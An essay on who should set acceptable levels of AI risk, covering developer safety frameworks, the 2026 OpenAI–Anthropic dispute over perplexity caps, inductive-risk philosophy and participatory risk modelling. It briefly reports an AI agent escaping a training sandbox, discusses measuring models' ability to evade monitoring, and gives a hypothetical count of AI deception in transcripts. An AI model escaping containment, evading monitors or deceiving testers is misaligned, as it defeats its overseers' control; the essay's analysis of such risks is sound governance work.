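For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of about 1 death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the level of risk that people accept in everyday life. His design target was far stricter, at 1 in 100 million. (The passage that Khlaaf and Myers West quote also gives the target as 0.1 deaths per million people, which is 1 in 10 million, so one of the two figures must be a slip.)

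Even Starr's looser limit would be demanding if applied to AI. Carlsmith's estimate of a 5% chance of catastrophe over half a century works out to about 0.1% a year. If the catastrophe killed everyone, each person's yearly risk of death would be ten times Starr's looser limit. The comparison is rough because Carlsmith's catastrophe need not kill everyone, but it suggests that a regulator who borrowed the nuclear standard would find the risk he estimated intolerable.

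Khlaaf and Myers West accuse developers of filling a gap that governments left. In April 2025, after the French summit that was supposed to follow up on Seoul, governments still had no international agreement on how much AI risk to tolerate. Developers set their own levels and, in doing so, changed the meaning of older safety terms. In aviation or nuclear power, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a threshold for a particular use. Google DeepMind's framework instead uses the safety case to help set the threshold, so the standard depends partly on the argument that is supposed to show the system meets it.

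Many of the developers' claims also include no numbers. The Safety Integrity Level, a scale common in industry, requires a protective system at its top level to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and one at its lowest level to fail at most once in ten. Evidence can show whether a shutdown valve meets such a figure, but it is much harder to say what evidence would show that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" when nobody has defined a catastrophe or said how unlikely it has to be.

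Khlaaf and Myers West also complain that developers use the arms race with China to justify accepting more danger. Under the formula, if a miss is 99 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is 1%. If developers then claim that a pause would hand the lead to a hostile power, and this makes a false alarm ten times as bad while the harm from a disaster stays the same, the threshold rises to about 9%, although nobody has learned anything new about whether the AI is safe. Khlaaf and Myers West consider the claim unfounded. Others take it seriously, but either way it is a judgement about foreign policy, and an AI company has no special authority to make it.

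Developers have several reasons for setting their own thresholds. They see dangerous capabilities first, and they must make release decisions long before a legislature could pass a law about the model. OpenAI revised its framework partly because new methods let it improve and release models more often. Unlike a nuclear plant, a general-purpose model has neither a known purpose nor parts with a record of failures. OpenAI says it shares what it learns so that society can make well-informed choices, which implies that the final choices are not the company's.

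Khlaaf and Myers West answer the point about general-purpose models by arguing that nobody can certify a "generic" vehicle either. Regulators approve a particular aircraft for particular conditions, and they could do the same for each serious use of AI. This is a good answer for AI that helps select military targets, but a weaker one for dangers that arise before any use. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. No customer had yet chosen a use for that system.

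The historical contrast is also a little too simple. Starr was himself an engineer proposing how much risk the public should accept from nuclear power, but other people could reject his limits. The developers' reasons support a similar role for AI companies, which could measure the danger, suggest a threshold and act on it in an emergency, but those reasons don't justify letting the companies make the final decision as well.

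### The dispute over perplexity

By late 2026 the leading companies were openly saying that they needed shared limits, and they began to argue about what to measure. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform common safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in four every time, its perplexity is 4, and if it gives one in two, its perplexity is 2. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and before reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for things like solving problems and writing working code.

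Pachocki suggested that companies commit not to pass a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) can become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

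Anthropic answered within days. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's loss figures, but names three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

The first drawback is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns during reinforcement learning. Faisal gives the figures Kaplan used, which combine OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of a general index of AI capabilities.

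| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A cap at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found a similar problem over a longer period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), he observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A cap just below GPT-4's level would have done little to slow progress in that period. Such a cap would matter more now, because pretraining has improved sharply since GPT-5.3.

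According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan also thinks a company could make its loss look worse at almost no cost and without weakening the model. He expects a cap on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intended. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

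Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an example of gaming in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. They point out that a model that never uses the letter Z could still be extremely capable. It would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its measured perplexity would be infinite and it would comply with any limit. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might miss subtler ones, and it is not always clear what counts as a trick.

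The two companies' positions are closer than this may suggest. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity leaves out progress after pretraining, and he wanted other measurements alongside it. Kaplan wants to track loss along with the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also let outside auditors work inside companies to check the figures. Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be useful even by itself, though less useful than other ways of slowing down. They worry that companies would keep finding better methods during the slowdown without using them, so progress would leap forward if the limit were lifted or broken.

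There is some evidence on how much a cap could slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download and found that, among those with the same perplexity, capability still rose about 52% as fast as at the frontier of such models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a gain that now takes a year would take about 23 months under a cap. Ivanov is unsure it would, particularly once a cap gave companies a reason to put all their effort into other kinds of training.

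The more important problem for democratic legitimacy is that perplexity does not measure harm. Pachocki himself lists its distance from practical safety tests as a weakness. To justify any limit, someone would have to estimate the chance of disaster at that level of perplexity and decide whether it was acceptable, a decision that again depends on both costs in the formula. Kaplan's measures, especially the one for evading monitors, are closer to the danger, but limits based on them would require the same estimate and decision.

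The choice of measure also determines which models a limit would stop. Each company can work out in advance how its own models would fare, but outsiders mostly can't, because each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test, which would at least let outsiders check which models a limit would stop.

OpenAI's leaders left the hardest parts open. As Constantin notes, their post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. It does say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. *Governance of superintelligence*, an earlier OpenAI statement, similarly said that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that the company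 did not yet know how to design a process for this.

Companies still set their own limits. On the day of OpenAI's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, adds that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. These may be sensible precautions, but the people at risk have no vote on whether 14 days is long enough.

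### What a survey would have to ask

One way to involve the public is to ask people how much risk they would accept. Most familiar questions about AI don't measure this. For instance, most US adults in the Pew survey feared too little regulation more than too much, so they seem to think that p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F. They could think disaster is likely or that it would be terrible, so we can't infer their threshold from this answer.

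Asking people directly for a number creates other problems. A yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to about 5% over 50 years, but someone who accepts the first figure may well reject the second. Many people would probably also answer "zero" if the question didn't mention what they would have to give up. Few people apply a threshold of zero in their own lives, since taken literally it means avoiding anything with the slightest chance of harm, regardless of the benefits.

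Starr's method of looking at the risks people already run avoids hypothetical questions. But people who drive to work get something in return and can sometimes choose not to drive, while nobody can opt out of a risk that AI poses to everyone. People's willingness to drive is therefore poor evidence that they would accept such a risk.

A better survey would describe both mistakes. Respondents might read that a two-year pause would cost each household $1,000 and delay some new medicines, and that a disaster would kill a million people. They would then give the highest chance of disaster at which they would still let development continue. Other respondents, chosen at random, would see the same question with a cost of $2,000, or with the risk written as "1 in 1,000" instead of "0.1%". If the higher cost raised people's thresholds, they would at least be weighing the two mistakes against each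 other, but their answers would be too unstable to put into a rule if the change in notation shifted the thresholds just as much.

Even good answers would differ from person to person. If 60% of people would accept a 5% risk and 40% would accept no more than 0.1%, a survey can measure the split, but somebody still has to decide whether the 60% may expose everyone else to the higher risk.

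## Whether experts may make value judgements for everyone

Experts could try to stay out of that decision by reporting the 5% and letting others say whether it is acceptable. Many scientists see their job this way, and philosophers call this principle the value-free ideal. It allows social, ethical and political values to influence which questions scientists study and what people do with the answers, but not how scientists gather, analyse and interpret evidence.

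The value-free ideal allows values to guide which questions experts study. Choosing human extinction as the outcome of a risk graph is a choice of question, so a defender of the ideal could accept every criticism of that choice and still insist that the probabilities are free of values. The argument from inductive risk, however, applies to the probabilities themselves.

### Rudner and Douglas on the cost of error

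*The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Richard Rudner, 1953) gives the classic argument that scientists make value judgements as part of their work. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when it is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking a drug for a lethal dose of poison should demand more certainty than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects.

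Statisticians make this choice whenever they pick a significance level, the chance of a false alarm they will tolerate in a test. With the same data, a stricter level means fewer false alarms but more missed effects, and no observation can show which error is worse. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves this.

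Heather Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* (2007) extends the argument to the judgements scientists make before they reach a conclusion. In a 1978 study, researchers gave three groups of rats different doses of dioxin, kept a fourth as a control, and examined slides of their livers after two years. Over the next 14 years, three other groups re-examined the slides and disagreed about how many rats had liver cancer. Counting doubtful slides as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous and risks needless regulation, while counting them as healthy risks more cancer in people. An industry-sponsored re-examination led to weaker water-quality standards in Maine.

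People who test AI systems face the same problem. Suppose they read 1,000 transcripts of an AI at work and find 5 clear cases of deception and 20 that might be either deception or honest error. The rate that goes into the risk model is 0.5% if they leave out the doubtful cases and 2.5% if they include them. A modeller who receives only the final rate cannot tell that the testers made this choice.

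Douglas thinks that values may affect how much evidence a claim needs and which errors are more tolerable, but that they can't count as evidence for the claim. Wanting dioxin to be safe, for example, is no reason to believe that it is.

### Jeffrey's reply and the trouble with exact probabilities

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should only assign probabilities to hypotheses, not accept them. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. If the batch has a 99% chance of being safe, a vet might reasonably give it to a pet monkey, while a doctor might reasonably refuse to give it to a child. Both can use the probability to make their own decision, whereas a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" would suit only one of them.

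Carlsmith roughly follows this advice by giving a probability without a threshold. The approach has democratic appeal because the people who bear the consequences, or their representatives, can apply their own values to the number. Jeffrey admitted that it requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports probabilities, that it would be hard to put into practice, and that it looks nothing like ordinary science. Textbooks, for example, state the laws of electromagnetism without attaching a probability to them.

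Rudner had anticipated the reply that scientists can simply report probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, and so has to decide again whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either. Jeffrey's answer works for an ideal reasoner with an exact degree of belief in everything, but real people often have to settle on a figure. Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood, so he had to choose to write down 5%.

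Adding a margin of error helps only if someone can estimate the margin. Douglas gives the example of researchers who use death certificates to find out what people died of. The certificates are unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows the error rate well enough to account for it in the calculation.

### How priorities change a model's probabilities

The philosopher Eric Winsberg found another problem with Jeffrey's reply in climate science, and Parker and Winsberg (2017), in *Values and evidence*, extended the argument to scientific models in general. They start with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating the probability of a hypothesis H when new evidence e arrives. B stands for everything else that is known:

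P(H | e, B) = P(H | B) × P(e | H, B) / P(e | B)

The formula contains no value judgements. But B often includes far too much knowledge for anyone to compute with, so scientists replace part of it with a simplified model and calculate P(H | e, B′), where B′ is the model plus whatever other knowledge they can handle. What they simplify depends on their priorities. A weather agency that cares most about rain in its own country will tolerate errors about Antarctica. With different priorities, it would have built a different model and got different probabilities from the same knowledge.

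Modellers often cannot correct a forecast afterwards for the influence of early priorities. They build large models in layers over many years, and may represent one process in a way that offsets errors in another. By then, nobody can tell what the forecast would have been with different priorities.

Parker and Winsberg's argument requires only that modellers care more about getting some quantities right than others. People whose concerns ranked low may then end up with worse forecasts. The modellers don't need a view on whether false alarms are worse than misses. Parker and Winsberg also don't accuse anyone of wishful thinking, because the modellers are not choosing a model for the answer it gives.

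Wendy Parker argued earlier, in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited* (2014), that Winsberg exaggerated the influence of social values. A team may add one process to its model before another simply because it already has the code or knows that subject best. This is a fair correction about how scientists work, but it makes little difference to legitimacy, because the people affected have no more say in a choice made for convenience than in one made on principle.

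AI risk graphs are usually much smaller than climate models, so modellers can more easily change an early choice and see how the result changes, but they have much less established knowledge to build on. According to the chapter *Making Uncertainties Explicit*, Jeffrey's ideal is achievable where choices of method add little uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, and where scientists and decision-makers are unlikely to manipulate or misunderstand the figures. AI risk modelling probably fits this ideal even less well than climate science, which the chapter concludes is a poor fit.

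Misunderstanding is likely. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University give the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who considered herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. They would reserve that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

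Katie Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that people who advise policymakers have to make value judgements for practical reasons. For instance, an adviser who must label a 5% risk "low", "moderate" or "high" needs a view about how much risk is too much. Reporting the probability is still better than reporting only a verdict, because it leaves fewer of these judgements to experts. But experts still have to make some, so we need to know what could entitle them to do so.

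### Politicians set the goals and experts find the means

Democracies already let unelected experts, such as central bankers, make decisions that bind everyone. The usual justification is a division of labour in which elected politicians choose the goals and experts work out how to reach them. Fjørtoft (2023), in *Inductive Risk and the Legitimacy of Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, identifies two reasons for this arrangement. Politicians may be tempted to manipulate interest rates for short-term gain and cause inflation later, so they guard against this by giving the power to a central bank. Experts also know things that politicians don't, and independence protects their findings from political pressure.

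This division works only if the experts' half contains no value judgements, and inductive risk is the strongest objection to it because it shows that the experts' half usually does. For example, in the second half of the twentieth century, many economists came to believe that low inflation does not cause higher unemployment in the long run, which would mean that central banks could set a very low inflation target with almost no harm. Fjørtoft cites an estimate that, if they were wrong, a target of zero inflation would put 2.3 million Americans out of work and cost more than $400 billion a year. Someone had to judge whether the theory was certain enough to risk those jobs, and politicians' instructions to keep prices stable did not settle that question.

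An AI law could have the same gap. Suppose a legislature required companies to keep the yearly chance of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000. Modellers would still choose which paths to include, how to treat doubtful test results and whether to use the mean or the median when experts disagree.

### Experts borrow the public's values

Fjørtoft accepts that experts will make value judgements, but wants them to use the public's values instead of their own. He takes the idea from the philosopher Andrew Schroeder. Experts could learn these values from surveys, referendums or deliberative forums. They would then filter out plainly illegitimate values, such as racism, and correct any that rest on factual mistakes. Schroeder thinks this would often be fairly easy, since there is already plenty of data about public values.

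When experts can't accommodate all the conflicting values, Schroeder would have them prefer the more common ones. Monte Cairns, in *The WHO and the 'Whose Values?' Problem*, worries that the same minority could then lose every time. Democracies have ways to limit this, such as electoral districts that protect thinly populated regions, but an expert who simply looks up the majority view in a survey has no equivalent.

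The step of correcting mistakes may be an even bigger problem for AI. For example, most people in a survey might accept a 2% chance of catastrophe in return for faster medical progress. If the modellers think people say this only because they wrongly trust companies to keep AI under control, they might "correct" the figure to 0.1%. But experts themselves disagree about whether companies can keep control, so the modellers would be overruling the public on a disputed question and presenting the result as the public's own values.

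### The public decides only where the stakes are highest

Consulting the public about every value judgement would be too slow, so Fjørtoft proposes a sliding scale on which an institution needs more democratic input as uncertainty grows and the consequences of error get worse. An agency with a narrow task and reliable science may only need to publish its value judgements. Fjørtoft puts central banks in the middle and the EU border agency Frontex near the top, because migration is hard to predict and Frontex's assessments can lead to action against migrants. A model that could trigger a pause in AI development would score high on both uncertainty and the consequences of error.

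Deciding which judgements have high stakes also requires a value judgement. Fjørtoft replies that the scale is meant for assessing institutions from the outside, not for officials to apply directly. That avoids the circularity in theory but leaves officials without a rule. A committee looking for important choices to open to the public would probably have missed the sorting of rat liver slides, because it sounds like routine laboratory work.

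Cairns suggests a clearer dividing line, in which the public would settle definitions and experts would decide whether a particular case meets them. He bases this on the World Health Organization's handling of swine flu. In 2003 the WHO described an influenza pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses", and governments wrote their emergency plans with that description in mind. In May 2009, with the new virus spreading, the WHO dropped those words, and in June it declared a pandemic that turned out to be mild. The decision belonged to the WHO's director-general, advised by a committee of 15 that met in private.

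Cairns compares experts who make value judgements for everyone to a jury that changes the law to fit the defendant. Elected legislators define slander, and jurors then weigh the evidence in each case without asking what the public thinks. Few people would call their verdicts undemocratic. The public could likewise define "catastrophe" and leave experts to apply the definition. Definitions change much less often than experts apply them, so this would place a fairly light burden on scientists.

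The comparison with juries omits that the law also fixes how sure a criminal jury must be before it convicts. Suppose the public defined an AI catastrophe as a million deaths, but experts decided whether a probability of 1% or 20% was enough to justify acting. The experts would then control the choice that Rudner's argument is about. Even if the public settles only a few things, it should set the standard of proof.

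### Good results justify the authority

A fourth view is that only outcomes matter, so if experts' decisions make some people better off and nobody worse off, people have little reason to complain that they didn't get a vote. Fjørtoft objects that this treats the outcomes as known in advance. Even in product safety, which is supposed to be the easy case, regulators have reached opposite conclusions about the weedkiller glyphosate. Stone and Mittelstadt reject this view on principle because they hold that good results don't entitle anyone to power over others.

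Another objection is practical and applies especially to AI catastrophe, where the results of the experts' decisions would become clear only when it was too late to replace them. Suppose one group of experts keeps the yearly chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, while another lets it rise to 1%. The chance of getting through ten years safely is 99% under the first group (0.999¹⁰) and 90% under the second (0.99¹⁰), so ten years without a catastrophe would be very weak evidence that the experts in charge were the careful ones.

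### Narayanan and Kapoor on forecasts and coercion

Governments that restrict AI because of a risk estimate use force as well as expertise. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in a liberal democracy the state owes people a justification for limiting their freedom, and that a controversial belief reasonable people can reject is not enough. The justification matters most when a policy imposes heavy burdens and some people bear much more than others. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would hurt the companies and users who benefit from them. An official who imposes such a restriction should be able to explain where the risk estimate came from.

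They see three ways to justify an estimate, and think that all of them fail for human extinction caused by AI.

1. Past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and choosing a different comparison group might change the answer by about 20%. Nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened.
2. Theory. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, because the system is purely physical. No such theory covers technological progress and politics.
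3. Personal judgement. In a tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade each other. Their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 still differed enormously.

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

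A good record on other questions does not show whose estimate to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Their scores differ only slightly, and only on events rarer than that floor. Telling them apart takes roughly 1/ε⁴ forecasts under one common scoring rule and 1/ε⁶ under another, where ε is the floor. For a floor of 1%, that is a hundred million forecasts under the first rule and a trillion under the second.

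Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that risk estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to study it. They do not object to using such forecasts in research or private decisions. But they argue that governments should not restrict AI development because of them, and should choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

Forecasters reply that calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but a vaguer one than a number. Narayanan and Kapoor state that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and it is hard to see how they could know this without estimates of the kind they reject.

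Forecasters also value how estimates change as evidence arrives. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while published commentators still disagreed. The invasion began on 24 February. But wars have many precedents and this question had an answer within weeks, so the success is only weak evidence that forecasts of extinction are reliable. It is stronger evidence for forecasts of the earlier steps in a risk graph, such as an AI agent escaping from a test environment, as one did at OpenAI in September 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones for similar reasons.

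The critics therefore have the better argument on one important point, which is that a figure of 5%, with no explanation that outsiders can examine, should not be enough to ban anything.

### Doing nothing also imposes risk

Narayanan and Kapoor's case is weaker on the burden of proof, which they place on people who want restrictions. A government that permits a dangerous technology has also made a decision, and the people exposed to it may never have agreed. One reader commented under the essay that if uncertainty makes high estimates of the risk unjustifiable, it does the same to very low ones. The belief that the risk is negligible is also controversial, and reasonable people can reject it.

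Suppose that, given the harm each of the two possible mistakes would do, a restriction is worthwhile if the risk is above 1%, and that estimates of the risk run from nearly zero to 12%. The evidence then can't settle whether to restrict, so the outcome depends on which side has to prove its case. Douglas argues that values should determine how heavy a burden of proof is. Narayanan and Kapoor's choice of where to put the burden is therefore a value judgement about which mistake is worse.

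Under existing law, who bears the burden of proof depends on the activity. People can usually publish a book without first proving it is harmless, but a company generally has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. Releasing a small AI model resembles publishing in some ways. Training a system that its makers might be unable to control is more like selling an untested medicine, except that it could also kill people who never chose to take the risk.

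Low estimates can also mislead because they may assume that people will act to reduce the risk. If we were certain that we could deflect any dangerous asteroid, the forecast chance of a disastrous impact would be almost zero, but it would be foolish to cancel the deflection programme as a result. Similarly, a forecaster who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38% may be counting on governments to intervene, so a government that did nothing because of that estimate would undermine the assumption behind it.

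The point about inaction also has limits. It means that officials who allow a risky project owe an explanation to the people exposed, just as they owe one to a company whose project they stop, but it doesn't prove that a government should restrict AI. Anyone can imagine a disaster from almost any new technology, and little would be legal if imposing risk without consent were enough to forbid something.

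### The case against wider public control

The obvious objection to giving the public more control is that most people know little about AI. Douglas gives a good example of a risk that only specialists could assess. Before the first atomic test in 1945, several physicists realised that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe calculated that the chance was infinitesimal. Few people outside Los Alamos could have thought of the danger, let alone calculated it. Douglas also doubts that outside overseers could take over scientists' value judgements. The overseers would have to follow the research at every stage, and scientists would probably resent them and think less about the consequences themselves.

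This is a strong argument for having experts make the estimates, but a weaker one for letting them decide what risk is acceptable. Bethe's knowledge of physics gave him no special authority on what chance of killing everyone is low enough to accept. Limited knowledge also counts against experts outside their own field. AI researchers may know little about how courts, voters or labour markets would react to a crisis. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants in the 2022 tournament gave for their estimates, and found mostly the same sort of speculation as ordinary people's.

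A majority can be biased or ignore a minority that would suffer most, whether it is a majority of voters or of an expert panel. Only two members of the panel of 272 described earlier said they came from Africa. Voters can remove a government, and constitutions give minorities some protection, but people outside an expert panel usually have no way to remove its members. Public opinion should still have no influence on some decisions, such as whether a particular company broke a safety rule. That decision should depend on the evidence, as in Cairns's example of the jury.

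Public control also takes time and money. Cairns notes that value judgements arise at every stage of research, so putting each one to the public would leave scientists with little time for science. Experts who decide among themselves mostly avoid this problem. The time and money needed are a good reason to ask the public about only a few choices that govern many others, but they don't justify excluding the public altogether.

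Finally, the people with the most at stake may be unable to vote. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote on AI risk would leave out 96% of the people a global catastrophe could kill. Future generations can't vote anywhere. Both groups are just as absent from expert panels. Researchers who care deeply about future people might claim to speak for them, but nobody appointed them, and Cremer and Kemp's criticism suggests they would bring their own unusual view of what the future should be.

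Experts don't face elections, so they may find it easier than politicians to accept sacrifices now for benefits decades away. People make the same argument for independent central banks. This advantage largely disappears if the experts work for a company racing its rivals to release the next model.

An international body could give foreigners a say. The WHO's assembly has representatives from 194 member states and decides by consensus or clear majority. But Cairns cites evidence that weaker states may be unwilling to defy powerful neighbours, creditors or trading partners. A similar assembly on AI could face the same problem, because a few countries own most of the advanced systems and the others may depend on them for access.

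## How risk models are built with affected people

If the public only defined the catastrophe and set the acceptable level of risk, specialists would still choose the causes, the links between them and the numbers. Participatory modelling gives part of that work to people with a stake in the decision. Researchers have tried it for decades on floods, fisheries and company strategy, mostly with small groups who already knew the problem well.

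Building a risk model with affected people usually takes seven steps. Organisers choose the participants and agree on a question with them. Participants draw maps of causes and effects, which someone then merges. The group assigns a strength or probability to each link, tests the model and decides what to do. Organisers can share control at one step and take it back at the next, so a process that looks open can still leave most of the choices to specialists.

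### Choosing the people and the question

Organisers have almost complete control over who takes part. In 2007, researchers from several British universities wanted to study flooding around Pickering, a market town in the Ryedale district of North Yorkshire. They advertised in local newspapers, shop windows and libraries for people interested in floods. According to the Ryedale Flood Research Group's *Making Space for People* (2008), eight local people joined, and the group met seven times over a year.

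*Coproducing flood risk knowledge* (Landström, Whatmore and colleagues, 2011) explains that the group's eight members took part as individuals and did not represent farmers, councils or campaign groups. People who speak for others find it harder to change their minds. But nobody had authorised the eight to speak for the town, which was a drawback because flood measures often move risk from some people to others. The group pointed out that cutting back river maintenance may help the many people downstream but increases the risk for the few upstream.

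Organisers can instead recruit people of different ages, jobs and incomes. Aminpour, Schwermer and Gray (2021) caution in *Do social identity and cognitive diversity correlate in environmental stakeholders?* that this assumes people from different social groups also think differently, which may not be true.

A varied group may not have to be very large. *Stakeholder diversity matters* (Jones, Santos and colleagues, 2025) used a survey of 210 anglers and fishing guides about the quality of bonefish fishing in South Florida since 1975. Random groups of 66 gave averages within about 3% of the full group's, and groups of 20 within about 7%. But the team measured error against the average of the same 210 people, so it would not have detected a mistake that all the respondents shared.

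The Ryedale members had unusual control over the question. The project's two flood modellers had planned to use a program called CRUM2D to study how land management upstream affects flooding. At the second meeting, members marked possible remedies on large maps without worrying about cost. They became interested in small dams upstream and in clearing plants and sediment from the rivers. CRUM2D couldn't represent the dams, but the modellers had also written a much simpler tool as a teaching aid. They developed that tool instead and dropped CRUM2D after the third meeting.

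The new question led to a different solution. Consultants for the Environment Agency, the public body responsible for flood risk, had tested two upstream reservoirs and concluded that only flood walls, which were too expensive, would protect the town well enough. The group's model suggested that a few low earth dams, which let the normal flow through and hold back the excess, could reduce the risk fairly cheaply. The group could not have tested this idea if the modellers had insisted on using the program they brought.

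### Drawing and merging the maps

To learn how an AI system for sorting emergency patients could harm them, a hospital might ask a nurse and an engineer to each draw a fuzzy cognitive map. This is a set of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, each with a number between −1 and +1. The sign shows whether the cause raises or lowers the effect, and the size shows how strongly. The numbers are not probabilities, so +0.4 doesn't mean a 40% chance.

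Participants have the most control at this step, since each decides which arrows to draw. Organisers can still steer them by supplying a list of variables. A list makes the maps easier to compare, but people may not think to add a cause that isn't on it.

The organiser usually merges the maps by averaging the numbers on each arrow, but has to decide what to do when only one person has drawn a particular arrow.

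| Arrow | Nurse | Engineer | Average if a missing arrow counts as 0 | Average of those who drew it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcrowding → staff checks on the AI | −0.8 | not drawn | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Staff checks on the AI → harm to patients | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| AI errors → harm to patients | +0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.6 |

The nurse believes that overcrowding harms patients because busy staff stop checking the AI's advice. In the nurse's own map, multiplying the weights along that path gives an effect of (−0.8) × (−0.6) = +0.48. In the merged map, the effect is +0.16 if missing arrows count as zero and +0.32 if they don't. Counting them as zero cuts the nurse's concern to a third of its size, although the engineer never disputed it and may never have worked on a crowded ward.

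As with experts' probabilities, averaging can hide a disagreement. If one person thinks an automatic alarm makes staff more careful (+0.6) and another thinks it makes them complacent (−0.6), the average is zero and the arrow disappears, even though both think the alarm matters.

Some researchers first average the maps within each group and then take the median across groups. If nurses put the first arrow at −0.8 while engineers and managers leave it out, the median of −0.8, 0 and 0 is 0, so the combined map omits the nurses' arrow. Taking the median is a reasonable way to filter out one group's prejudices, but it also filters out anything that only one group is in a position to know.

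Whoever merges the participants' maps has a lot of power, and participants may not notice because the work looks like routine arithmetic. Keeping the separate maps alongside the merged one helps. In *Understanding fishers' wellbeing through participatory processes in fisheries management*, Micha and Kelling mapped each stakeholder's own account of what leads to wellbeing before combining the maps, so their method at least shows how the accounts differ.

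### Putting numbers on the arrows

A fuzzy cognitive map can run as a simple simulation. Each variable starts with a value between 0 and 1, and the software updates all of them repeatedly:

new value = f(current value + sum of (arrow strength × value of each cause))

The function f is an S-shaped curve that keeps every result between 0 and 1. After enough rounds the values usually settle. The user can then hold one variable at a new level, such as high overcrowding, and run the simulation again to see what else changes. The map can include loops, such as when patients harmed by the AI stay longer and make the ward more crowded. The results show the direction and relative size of changes, but not how likely a death is.

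In a participatory Bayesian network, participants choose the variables and the arrows between them, which can't form loops, and then help fill in the probability tables. Filling in the tables is the hard part, because a harm with five yes-or-no causes requires 32 nearly identical questions, and few volunteers will patiently answer them all.

One shortcut is to ask people only about the best and worst cases and have software fill in the rest. Suppose nurses put the chance of serious harm to a patient at 2% when the AI makes no error, staff check its advice and the ward is quiet. They put it at 20% when the AI makes an error, staff don't check and the ward is busy. If the software adds the same amount for each problem, it fills in 8% for one problem and 14% for two. But if staff catch nearly every AI error when they check, an error alone should leave the chance close to 2%, so the nurses might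 well reject the 8%, which they never gave.

A Bayesian network can also preserve a disagreement between groups. The modeller gives each group its own probability tables and adds a variable for whose estimates to use. If the nurses' tables produce a 12% chance of harm and the engineers' tables produce 4%, weighting the groups equally gives 8%, but a reader can switch to either group's answer.

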